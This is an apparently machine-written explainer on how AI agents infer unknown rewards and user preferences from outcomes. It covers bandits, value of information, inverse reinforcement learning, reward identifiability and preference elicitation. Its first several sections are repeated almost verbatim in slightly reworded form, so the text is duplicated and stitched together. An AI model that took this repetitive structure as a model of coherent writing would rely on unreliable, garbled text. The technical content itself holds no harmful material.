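# How agents learn unknown rewards and user preferences from outcomes, and when they have reason to experiment

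## What does it mean to learn a reward from outcomes?

An agent learns a reward from outcomes when it has to act well on someone's behalf without knowing what that person wants, and can find out only from what happens after it acts. For example, an AI assistant answering a user's first question does not know whether the user prefers a short reply or a long one. It sends one or the other, observes the reaction, and chooses again. A doctor trying treatments on a patient is in a similar position, and Foster and Rakhlin (2023) use that case to introduce the difficulty in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*. To decide well, the doctor needs to know what each treatment would do, but sees the effects only of the treatments given.

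The mathematical study of such problems dates back to at least 1933. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces Thompson sampling, an algorithm still widely used, to that year, when it was proposed as a way to divide experimental effort between two options in clinical trials.

### Rewards, outcomes and beliefs

A reward function assigns a number to each action or outcome, measuring how good it is for the user or the designer. An outcome is whatever the agent observes after acting, such as a payoff, a rating, a correction or the user's next choice. In many textbook problems the outcome is the reward, so the two are easy to confuse. Russo and colleagues distinguish them in their notation, where an action produces an outcome y and the agent's reward is r(y), with r a function the agent knows. For example, an online shop that observes a sale knows what the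 sale is worth. A hidden reward is a reward function that the agent does not know and must infer.

How hard it is to infer the reward depends on what the agent observes. In the standard case, it observes the reward itself, with noise. For example, a treatment may help one patient and fail the next, but the doctor cares about its average effect and can estimate that more accurately by treating more patients. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, study a harder case in which the agent observes outcomes but never rewards. Each action in their model produces a 1 with some unknown probability φ and a 0 otherwise. The human has an unknown preference θ, between 0 and 1, attached to each action, and the reward is θ if the outcome is 1 and 1 − θ if it is 0. An agent that repeats an action a thousand times will know φ quite precisely but will have learned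 nothing about θ, so it can predict what will happen without knowing whether that is good. To learn θ, it has to query the human, and each query reduces its reward by one unit.

Most assistants probably fall between these cases. A rating is a noisy measure of how satisfied the user was. When a user rewrites a draft instead of rating it, the assistant has to infer what the user wanted from the rewrite, which requires an assumption about how users with different wishes would have responded to the draft.

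An agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible reward functions. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising them. If R is a candidate reward function, a the action and o the outcome, then

$$P(R \mid a, o) = \frac{P(o \mid a, R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(o \mid a, R')\,P(R')}$$

To update its belief, the agent multiplies the old probability of each candidate by the probability of the observed outcome if that candidate were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. An outcome that is equally likely under every candidate therefore leaves the belief unchanged, however striking the outcome. A candidate that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes.

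When each outcome is either a success or a failure, an agent can learn with very little arithmetic. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It stores its whole belief about an action in two counts, both starting at 1, and adds one to the first after each success and one to the second after each failure. It estimates the success rate by dividing the first count by the sum of both, and it becomes more confident in that estimate as the sum grows.

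### Bandit problems and the greedy agent

The bandit problem is the simplest setting in which an agent's choices determine what it learns. The agent repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") whose average payoffs it doesn't know and can learn about only by trying them. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news site that picks a headline for each visitor and earns 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not. The site doesn't observe how the visitor would have responded to the other headlines. An agent explores when it chooses an option to learn from the outcome, and exploits when it chooses the option that looks best given its current beliefs.

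Researchers usually score an agent by its regret, the reward it has lost compared with always choosing the best option. If f(a) is the true average reward of arm a, a* is the best arm and the agent picks arm aₜ in round t, its regret after T rounds is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[f(a^*) - f(a_t)\big]$$

Regret counts losses made while learning as well as mistakes made afterwards, so the loss from an experiment still counts even if it led to a good decision. A reasonable minimum requirement is that regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds T grows. An agent that permanently settles on an inferior arm fails this test, because it loses the same amount every round and its regret grows in proportion to T.

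A greedy agent, meaning one that never explores on purpose, can fail in this way. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two arms. One arm always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. The agent tries each arm once and from then on picks whichever has the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the better arm gives 0 on its single trial. Its average is then 0, while the other arm's average stays at 1/2, so the agent never tries the better arm again. Foster and Rakhlin attribute the failure to partial feedback, meaning that the agent sees only the reward of the arm it chose. If it had seen both arms' rewards every round, the same greedy rule would have worked well.

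This can happen even without bad luck, when an option looks slightly worse and the agent knows little about it. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that has tried two actions a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third action five times, with 2 successes. The second and third actions both have an expected success rate of roughly 0.4, but the chance of being the best of the three is almost zero for the second and about 0.18 for the third. A greedy agent ignores this difference and keeps choosing the first action, probably forever.

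### A worked example: choosing a reply style

Suppose an assistant knows that its standard way of replying satisfies a user with probability 0.5. It could also try a new style, which satisfies the user with probability 0.8 if it suits them and 0.2 if it does not. The assistant thinks there is a 0.4 probability that the new style suits this user. After each reply, it can tell whether the user was satisfied, and a satisfied user counts as a reward of 1.

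The new style's expected success rate is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. This is below the standard reply's 0.5, so a greedy assistant sends the standard reply. The assistant learns nothing about the new style from this, so its belief stays at 0.4 and it makes the same choice in every later round. If the new style does suit the user, the assistant's chance of satisfying them is 0.3 lower in each round than it would be with the new style.

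Now suppose it tries the new style once. The try succeeds with probability 0.44, and 0.32 of that comes from the case where the style suits the user. After a success, Bayes' rule therefore gives a probability of 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73, that the style suits the user. The try fails with probability 0.56, and 0.08 of that comes from the case where the style suits the user, so after a failure the probability is 0.08 / 0.56, or about 0.14.

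| | Belief that the new style suits | Expected success of the new style | Better choice next | Expected success of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trial | 0.40 | 0.44 | Standard | 0.50 |
| After a success | 0.73 | 0.64 | New | 0.64 |
| After a failure | 0.14 | 0.29 | Standard | 0.50 |

Before the trial, the assistant does not know which of the last two rows it will end up in, but it can average over them: 0.44 × 0.64 + 0.56 × 0.50 = 0.56. One trial therefore raises expected success in each later round from 0.50 to 0.56.

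The increase of 0.06 is the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by deciding after an observation than before it. For a single trial of arm a, with b ranging over the arms available afterwards and r_b standing for the reward of arm b,

$$\mathrm{VOI}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_b \mathbb{E}[r_b \mid a, o]\Big] - \max_b \mathbb{E}[r_b]$$

The first term is the best the agent can do after seeing the outcome, averaged over the possible outcomes. The second is the best it can do now. The difference is never negative, since the agent can always ignore the outcome, and it is zero whenever no possible outcome would change the agent's choice. In the example, all of the value comes from the successful trial, because a failure would not change what the assistant does.

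The concept of the value of information comes from decision analysis. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* lists several definitions from the 1950s and 1960s: the expected monetary benefit of learning something before choosing, the expected increase in utility, and the most that one should pay to learn it. These can differ for a decision-maker who dislikes risk, but they agree for an assistant that counts only the average number of satisfied replies.

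Trying the new style also lowers the assistant's expected reward in that round from 0.50 to 0.44, a loss of 0.06. If one round remains after the trial, the expected gain from the trial equals this loss. If two or more remain, the gain is larger. The exploration method in *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (2015) weighs gain and loss in the same way. It scores each option by adding its immediate expected reward to the product of the one-step value of information and the number of trials remaining. With h rounds still to come, the new style scores 0.44 + 0.06h, and the standard style scores 0.50 for any h.

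Researchers in this area call the one-step quantity the knowledge gradient, and *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) applies it to choosing the next query in preference learning.

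## What does it mean to learn a reward from outcomes?

An agent learns a reward from outcomes when it has to act well on someone's behalf without knowing what that person wants, and can find out only from what happens after it acts. For example, an AI assistant answering a user's first question does not know whether the user prefers short or long replies. It sends one kind, observes the user's reaction, and chooses again. A doctor trying treatments on a patient faces much the same problem. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) use the doctor's case in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* to introduce the difficulty: good decisions require knowing what each option leads to, but the doctor sees the effects only of the treatments actually given.

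Mathematical work on such problems dates back to at least 1933. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) traces Thompson sampling, which is still widely used, to that year, when it was meant for dividing experimental effort between two options in clinical trials.

### Rewards, outcomes and beliefs

A reward function assigns each action or outcome a number that measures how good it is for the user or the designer. An outcome is whatever the agent observes after acting, such as a payoff, a rating, a correction or the user's next choice. In many textbook problems, the outcome is itself the reward. Russo and colleagues separate the two by writing the reward for an outcome y as r(y), where r is a function the agent knows. For example, an online shop that observes a sale knows what the sale is worth. A hidden reward is a reward function that the agent does not know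 and must infer.

The difficulty of learning a reward depends on what the agent observes. In the standard case, it observes the reward with noise, and repeating an action improves its estimate of the average. A doctor can learn how well a treatment works on average by giving it to many patients, even though it helps some and not others. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) studies a harder case, in which the agent observes outcomes but not their rewards. Each action produces a 1 with some unknown probability φ and a 0 otherwise. The human has an unknown preference θ, between 0 and 1, for each action, and the reward is θ if the outcome is 1 and 1 − θ if it is 0. An agent that repeats an action a thousand times will know φ quite precisely but will have learned nothing about θ, so it can predict how often each outcome will occur without knowing which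 one the human prefers. To learn θ, it has to query the human, and each query reduces its reward by one unit.

Most assistants probably fall somewhere between these cases. A rating is a noisy measure of the user's satisfaction. If a user rewrites the assistant's draft instead of rating it, the assistant has to infer what the user wanted from the rewrite, which requires an assumption about how users with different wishes would have behaved.

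An agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible reward functions. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising them. If R is a candidate reward function, a the action and o the outcome, then

$$P(R \mid a, o) = \frac{P(o \mid a, R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(o \mid a, R')\,P(R')}$$

To update its beliefs, the agent multiplies the old probability of each candidate reward by the probability of the observed outcome if that candidate were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. An outcome that is equally likely under every candidate therefore doesn't change the agent's beliefs, even if it looks striking. A candidate that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes.

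When each outcome is either a success or a failure, an agent can learn with very little arithmetic. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that starts out regarding every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It stores its whole belief about an action in two counts, both starting at 1, and adds one to the first after each success and to the second after each failure. It estimates the success rate as the first count divided by the sum of both, and becomes more confident in the estimate as the sum grows.

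### Bandit problems and the greedy agent

The bandit problem is the simplest setting in which an agent's choices determine what it learns. The agent chooses repeatedly among options ("arms") whose average payoffs are unknown, and it can learn about an option only by trying it. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news site that picks a headline for each visitor and earns 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not. The site observes nothing about the headlines it did not show. Exploration means choosing an option in order to learn from its outcome, and exploitation means choosing the option that looks best given the agent's current beliefs.

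Researchers usually score an agent by its regret, the reward it has lost compared with always choosing the best option. If f(a) is the true average reward of arm a, a* is the best arm and the agent picks arm aₜ in round t, its regret after T rounds is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[f(a^*) - f(a_t)\big]$$

Regret includes losses made while learning, so an experiment that loses reward adds to it even if it leads to good decisions later. A reasonable minimum is that regret per round should shrink towards zero over time. An agent that permanently settles on an inferior arm doesn't meet this standard, because it loses the same amount every round and its regret grows in proportion to T.

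A greedy agent, which never explores on purpose, can fail in this way. Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two arms. One pays 1/2 every time, and the other pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. The agent tries each arm once and then always picks whichever has the higher average so far. There is a 1/4 chance that the better arm pays nothing on its first trial. Its average is then 0 while the other arm's stays at 1/2, so the agent never tries the better arm again. Foster and Rakhlin attribute the failure to partial feedback, meaning that the agent sees only the reward of the arm it chose. The same greedy rule would have worked well if the agent had seen both arms' payoffs every round.

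A greedy agent can fail this way even without bad luck on an early trial, if an option looks worse and the agent has little data on it. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that has tried two actions a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third action five times, with 2 successes. The second and third actions both have an expected success rate of about 0.4, but the probability of being the best of the three is almost zero for the second and about 0.18 for the third. A greedy agent ignores this difference and keeps choosing the first action, probably forever.

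### A worked example: choosing a reply style

Suppose an assistant knows that its standard way of replying satisfies a user with probability 0.5. It can also try a new style, which satisfies the user with probability 0.8 if it suits them and 0.2 if it doesn't. The assistant puts the probability that the new style suits this user at 0.4. After each reply, it can tell whether the user was satisfied, and a satisfied user counts as a reward of 1.

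The new style's expected success is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. This is below the standard reply's 0.5, so a greedy assistant sends the standard reply. That reply gives it no information about the new style, so its belief stays at 0.4 and it makes the same choice in every later round. If the new style does suit the user, each standard reply is 0.3 less likely to satisfy them than a reply in the new style would be.

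Now suppose it tries the new style once. Success has probability 0.44, of which 0.32 comes from the case where the style suits the user. After a success, Bayes' rule therefore gives a belief of 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73, that the style suits the user. Failure has probability 0.56, of which 0.08 comes from that same case, so after a failure the belief is 0.08 / 0.56, or about 0.14.

| | Belief that the new style suits | Expected success of the new style | Better choice next | Expected success of that choice |
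|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trial | 0.40 | 0.44 | Standard | 0.50 |
| After a success | 0.73 | 0.64 | New | 0.64 |
| After a failure | 0.14 | 0.29 | Standard | 0.50 |

The assistant does not know whether the trial will succeed, but it can average over the two possible results: 0.44 × 0.64 + 0.56 × 0.50 = 0.56. One trial raises expected success in each later round from 0.50 to 0.56.

The increase of 0.06 is the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by deciding after an observation than before it. For a single trial of arm a, with b ranging over the arms available afterwards and r_b standing for the reward of arm b,

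$$\mathrm{VOI}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_b \mathbb{E}[r_b \mid a, o]\Big] - \max_b \mathbb{E}[r_b]$$

The first term is the best the agent can do after seeing the outcome, averaged over the possible outcomes. The second is the best it can do now. The difference is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the outcome, and it is zero when no possible outcome would change the agent's choice. In the example, all of the value comes from the chance of a success, because a failure would not change what the assistant does.

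The idea comes from decision analysis, and *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* lists definitions from the 1950s and 1960s: the expected monetary benefit of learning something before choosing, the expected increase in utility, and the most one should pay to learn it. These can differ for a decision-maker who dislikes risk, but they agree for an assistant that counts only the average number of satisfied replies.

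Trying the new style also lowers the assistant's expected reward in that round from 0.50 to 0.44, a loss of 0.06. With one round left after the trial, the expected gain from the trial equals this loss. With two or more, the gain exceeds it. One of the exploration rules in *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (2015) has this form. It adds an option's immediate expected reward to the one-step value of information multiplied by the number of trials remaining. With h rounds left after the current one, the total is 0.44 + 0.06h for the new style and 0.50 for the standard style.

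Researchers call the one-step quantity the knowledge gradient. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) uses it to choose a preference-learning algorithm's next query, and notes that it is hard to compute in general, because evaluating each candidate query requires averaging over possible outcomes and searching again for the best option under each one. The sum is short for two reply styles and two outcomes, but an agent with thousands of possible replies has to approximate it.

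If the assistant knew for certain whether the style suited the user, it would succeed with probability 0.8 in four cases out of ten and 0.5 in the rest, which averages 0.62. Certainty would therefore add 0.12 per round, and a single trial adds half of that. *Delightful Exploration* (2026) proves that one noisy trial of an arm is never worth more than the expected improvement from knowing that arm's true average. The proof assumes that a trial of one arm carries no information about the others. When it does carry some, as when a user's dislike of one long reply is evidence against every long reply, a trial can be worth more than this limit.

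The one-step formula can also undervalue a trial that is useful only if more trials follow. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (2016) explains that the formula treats the present choice as the last opportunity to learn. Suppose the assistant's first trial fails and its belief drops to 0.14. A success on a second trial would only bring the belief back to 0.4, where the standard reply is still the better choice, so the formula assigns the second trial a value of zero. But two successes in a row would bring the belief to 0.73 and change the decision. The expected gain from trying again, and once more if that works, outweighs the expected loss if at least fourteen rounds follow. The exact rule for when to stop trying therefore has to account for more than one step ahead.

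### One user or many

The 0.4 in the example can mean two different things, and they lead to different advice. Perhaps 40% of users like the new style and 60% do not. Or the style may suit either everyone or no one, with a 40% chance that it suits everyone.

The distinction matters because an AI product has two kinds of learner. The developer learns across many users and changes the model, and the deployed agent learns about one user or one task while acting. If tastes differ, a developer who must choose one style for everybody should keep the standard one, since the new style will average 0.44 however much data comes in. Only an agent that learns about each user separately can gain from the new style. If tastes are shared, one user's reaction is evidence about all the others, and the developer is in a far better position to experiment. A hundred trials would produce six fewer satisfied replies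 on average but would nearly settle the question, and the expected gain over a million later replies is about 120,000 more satisfied replies.

Jeon and Van Roy argue against the current practice in which developers gather information about human preferences before release, without much attention to the resources this takes, and the deployed model then uses it without exploring further. In their model, an agent that explores for a fixed period and then only exploits has regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because there is some chance that it missed the best action, however long it explored. Exploring again on a fixed schedule does not help, because an agent that queries people at the same rate forever keeps adding to its regret. These results concern growth rates in a deliberately simple problem. They do not establish how large the loss per round would be, and it might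 be small after a long enough first phase. But they do give a reason to doubt that all of the learning should happen before release.

The reply-style calculation also depends on conditions that may not hold for an actual assistant. The assistant in the calculation could tell a satisfied user from a dissatisfied one, and it knew how often each style would satisfy each type of user. In practice, many users say thank you out of politeness or leave without a word, so it can be unclear what an outcome reveals about the preference behind it. The assistant also knew how many rounds were left and considered only a single trial. The calculation therefore doesn't show when an agent should try an option that looks worse if it may keep trying for a long time. Finally, the calculation included only one assistant. If another had already tried the new style on the same user and shared the result, the first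 would have gained 0.06 per round without the loss of 0.06 from trying it. Each assistant would then have some reason to let the other go first.

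## What can choices and outcomes reveal about a hidden preference?

The assistant in the reply-style example could tell whether each reply had satisfied the user. Often, though, an assistant sees only what the user does next, and that action can have more than one explanation. Suppose a user deletes the second half of a reply. If people mostly delete text they don't want, the deletion is evidence that this user prefers short replies. But if the user is pasting the reply into a form with a word limit, they may have deleted the text only to make it fit.

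### Inferring a reward from behaviour

An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm takes observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem to AI researchers in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, class these algorithms among the methods that assume an optimal demonstrator. Under that assumption, each demonstration implies a set of inequalities: the reward for what the person did must be at least as high as the reward for anything else they could have done.

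These inequalities are both too weak and too strict. A reward function that assigns zero to everything satisfies all of them. But if a person who wants to get home quickly takes one wrong turn, the inequalities exclude the reward function that describes what they want. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian version of 2007 avoids the second problem by assuming that people choose better options more often, though not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the assumption as follows, where C is the set of options and r(c) is the reward of option c:

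$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The probability that a person chooses an option rises exponentially with its reward. The number β measures how reliably they choose well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best option, so the inequalities almost always hold. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form as the distribution that assumes the least about a person beyond the average amount by which their choices fall short of the best.

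With only two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons:

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,(r_1 - r_2))}$$

When β is 1, a reward gap of 0 gives a preference rate of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. An observer can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the reward gap from choices. If a user picks short replies over long ones 73% of the time, the implied gap is about 1. Developers of language models use the same formula to train reward models on human comparisons.

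An assistant can use the formula with Bayes' rule to update its beliefs after each choice. Suppose it thinks it equally likely that short replies are better by 1 and that long replies are better by 1. If the user picks a short reply, the probability that they prefer short ones rises from 0.50 to 0.73. After three such picks it is 0.95, and one pick of a long reply then lowers it to 0.88. An assistant that assumed error-free choices would be certain after the first pick and could not explain the long one.

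### One formula for many kinds of evidence

Jeon and colleagues argue that the same formula applies to much more than explicit comparisons. They call behaviour a reward-rational choice if an observer can treat it as an approximately rational choice from some set of options. The observer has to specify the options and the robot behaviour each one corresponds to.

| Evidence | Options the person had | What the chosen option corresponds to |
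|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on display | The behaviour they picked |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour they could have shown | The behaviour they showed |
| Correction | Every push they could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching off | Switching the robot off, or leaving it alone | The path up to that moment, then standing still |

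The set of options determines how much a choice reveals. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug. If a person chooses between a path over the rug and a path around it, and both reach the goal, their choice can show that they want the robot to stay off the rug, but not whether they want it to reach the goal. If they instead demonstrate the path around the rug, that is also evidence that they want the robot to reach the goal, because they could have demonstrated a path that ended elsewhere.

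In a demonstration or a correction, the observer has to guess which options the person had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward. For example, when a user rewrites a draft, an assistant that treats the rewrite as a demonstration will conclude that the new text is close to the best the user could have written, while one that treats it as a comparison will conclude only that the new text is better than the old. If a hurried user fixed two errors and left a clumsy paragraph alone, treating the rewrite as a demonstration would lead the assistant to conclude that the user wanted the clumsy paragraph.

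### What the evidence leaves open

Some facts about a reward function have no effect on choices, so no amount of data can recover them. If every option's reward rises by 5, the increase cancels out of the noisy-choice formula. A user who prefers draft A to draft B may like both or dislike both, and an observer can find out which only by also offering an option such as no draft. Scale is also ambiguous, because β and the rewards appear only as a product. If the user chooses A 73% of the time, the reward gap is 1 if β is 1 but 0.5 if β is 2, so an observer who doesn't know how carefully the user chooses can't tell how strong the preference is.

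When behaviour extends over several steps, an observer also can't tell when the reward arrives. Suppose one reward function gives a robot 1 for delivering a parcel, and another gives it 1 for picking the parcel up but subtracts 1 if the robot puts it down elsewhere or ends the day still holding it. Both total 1 for a day with a delivery and 0 for a day without one. Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's. Over a whole course of action, the added terms cancel except for one that depends only on the starting state, so the ranking of courses of action from that state doesn't change.

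Skalse and colleagues work out exactly what several kinds of data leave undetermined, assuming an unlimited supply of data and a known β.

| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Noisily rational behaviour | Shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of behaviour | Only the reward of events that cannot happen |
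| Error-free comparisons of the same stretches | Also the scale, and in some environments everything but the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because a person who sometimes makes mistakes makes fewer of them when one option is much better than the other, so their error rate reveals the size of the gap. Someone who never makes a mistake picks the better option every time, however small the gap. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on having unlimited data and on the errors following the assumed formula. Real people's errors probably don't follow the formula exactly, so I would be cautious about inferring precise reward gaps from them.

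Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the agent will do with the reward. If the same action is best under two candidate rewards, the agent doesn't need to know which is right. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are enough to compute the best behaviour in the environment the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they may reveal only how the person ranks the options. If someone ranks A above B and B above C, the agent still can't tell whether they would choose B for certain over an even chance of A or C.

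Learned preferences are harder to apply in new situations. Suppose a booking agent has learned from a user's choices that flying with a certain airline is worth 0.6 on average, at a time when 80% of its flights arrive on time. The user might value an on-time arrival at 1 and a late one at −1, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Values of 0.5 and 1 fit the data equally well, though it would be odd to prefer arriving late. If the airline's record worsens to 20% on time, the first reward function gives the airline an average value of −0.6 and the second gives it 0.9. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the odds of an action's results have changed, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can assign the action any value in the new environment.

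The theorem applies when the reward depends on where an action leads and the data reveal only the average value of each action. It no longer applies if the agent asks the user to compare a late arrival directly with an on-time one. Data from several environments with different odds also reduce the ambiguity. A related problem arises when an environment offers new options. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of a robot that learns to bake a cake in one kitchen. If the robot will only work in that kitchen, any reward that produces the right behaviour there will do. In another kitchen, two rewards that led to the same behaviour in the first may lead to different behaviour.

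### Odd preferences and mistakes

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the person turns preferences into choices. Choices alone can't confirm this. In the noisy-choice formula, reversing the sign of β and of every reward leaves each probability unchanged. A person who reliably picks what they like therefore behaves like a person with the opposite tastes who reliably picks what they dislike. The second description is absurd for most people, but an observer rejects it because of what it already believes about people, since the choices fit both descriptions.

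Less extreme cases are common. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may want the cake and mention the toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. An algorithm that trusts her words and one that trusts her actions will reach opposite conclusions with equal confidence. Bayes' rule doesn't resolve the conflict if both models are overconfident. Every candidate reward makes one of the two observations very improbable, and once the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, most of the probability may go to whichever candidate happens to be slightly less improbable.

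Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the agent should become less certain when its sources conflict. In one of their examples, Alice asks for the shortest flight but has usually booked cheap ones, and the options range from $1 for nine hours to $9 for one hour. An assistant that trusts only one source will book either the cheapest flight or the shortest. They propose that it instead keep some probability on rewards that favour each of the four flights, including the two in between, and check with Alice before booking. However, a less certain agent has less guidance on how to act, and they find that every method they test involves a tradeoff between staying uncertain and providing guidance.

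### When the person is still learning

The methods so far also assume that people know what they want. Someone trying out a new desk layout may not know yet, and their early choices are partly experiments. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot could help such a person. In each round, the human suggests an arm, and the robot pulls either that arm or another. The human then sees which arm the robot pulled and the resulting reward. The robot never sees the rewards, so it can learn about them only from the human's suggestions.

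Helping a person who already knows their preferences is easy in this model. As long as they suggest the best arm more often than any other, the robot can pull the most frequently suggested arm, and its total expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail when the person is still learning their preferences. Chan and colleagues show that early bad luck can make a greedy human permanently abandon the better arm. A robot that copies their most frequent suggestion then never tries that arm again either, because it treats a choice based on too little evidence as a preference.

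A robot that models the human as a learner can prevent this. Chan and colleagues prove that such a robot can make regret per round shrink to zero if the human suggests the arm with the best average so far more often than any other arm. The robot pulls every arm now and then, on a schedule that becomes sparser but never ends, and otherwise pulls the arm the human has suggested most. The scheduled pulls give the human the experience they would have missed.

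To do better than this, the robot needs to know what the human has observed. Suppose each arm gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the human follows "win-stay-lose-shift", suggesting the same arm again after a 1 and a random other arm after a 0. A person who follows this strategy alone keeps switching arms, because even the best arm sometimes gives 0, and their regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But the robot can infer the last reward exactly from each suggestion, so it can run the best possible bandit strategy as if it saw the rewards itself. A person with a better strategy may be harder to help if their choices reveal less about what they have observed.

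Chan and colleagues tested this in simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, using a neural network as the robot. With help, win-stay-lose-shift had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy, and earned 3.75 more reward than alone. Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, gained only 0.60 from help. A strategy that already does well has less room to improve, so these gains alone don't show that more informative choices make help more effective. But across the strategies they tested, those whose first five choices carried more information about the best arm also had lower regret with help, with a correlation of −0.82.

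When the robot wrongly assumed that the human already knew the best arm, it reduced the reward of four of the five learning strategies, by 3.95 in the worst case. All the humans in these experiments were simulated. The advantage of win-stay-lose-shift depends on the robot's ability to override the human's suggestions. When the human's choices took effect directly, the strategy became less attractive because each informative choice could also reduce the reward.

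An observer can also benefit from watching someone learn. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies the inverse bandit problem, in which an observer estimates the average reward of every arm from a learner's sequence of choices, without seeing any rewards. A demonstrator who already knows the best arm pulls it every time, which reveals nothing about how bad the others are. A learner tries the others and gives up on a terrible arm sooner than on a slightly inferior one, so the time at which they abandon an arm indicates how much worse it is than the best one.

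Guo and colleagues prove that the error in estimating an arm's reward can't in general fall faster than one over the square root of the number of times the learner tries that arm. Halving the error for an inferior arm therefore takes about four times as many trials of it, but an efficient learner rarely tries inferior arms. To estimate the rewards, an observer also needs the learner's exploration to respond to what it finds. If the learner tries arms at random for a fixed period and then commits to the apparent winner, the length of that period doesn't depend on the rewards, so the observer learns only which arm won.

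A learner's choices reflect their current beliefs, which may be wrong. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, therefore try to recover those beliefs instead of the true rewards. They study learners who choose at random, with probabilities that depend on how good each arm seems and how uncertain the learner is about it. In the ideal case, an observer who knows these probabilities and the learner's initial uncertainty can calculate exactly how much better the learner thinks one arm is than another. If the probabilities have to be estimated, the method works only while the learner is still exploring. Once the learner picks one arm 99% of the time, a tiny error in estimating the remaining 1% can produce a large error in the inferred gap.

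### Should a user describe a preference or show it?

A user could avoid much of this inference by telling the assistant what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether written instructions work better than past choices. Their 267 participants each chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The participants could look back at their own choices while writing, and their payment depended partly on what the agents chose. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 the participant's choices and another the instructions. Both predicted the participant's choices in 13 new pairs.

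The agent with the choices predicted 74% of the new decisions correctly, compared with 71% for the agent with the instructions and 65% for an agent with no information about the participant. The difference between the first two is statistically significant but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the more difficult or revealing pairs. Repeating the analysis with GPT-5.4 gave similar results.

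The instructions seem to be weak because of how people wrote them. When Claude wrote instructions based on a participant's 13 choices, an agent that saw only those instructions scored 73%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the score of the agent that saw the choices. People whose choices departed more often from standard expected-utility theory were harder to predict from either their instructions or their choices, and accuracy fell more with the instructions.

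Results varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. Participants also had to decide which of the two sources an agent should use for them. Excluding ties, 44% picked the worse source, which is not significantly different from guessing. Users who are allowed to decide how to communicate their preferences to an assistant therefore may not choose well.

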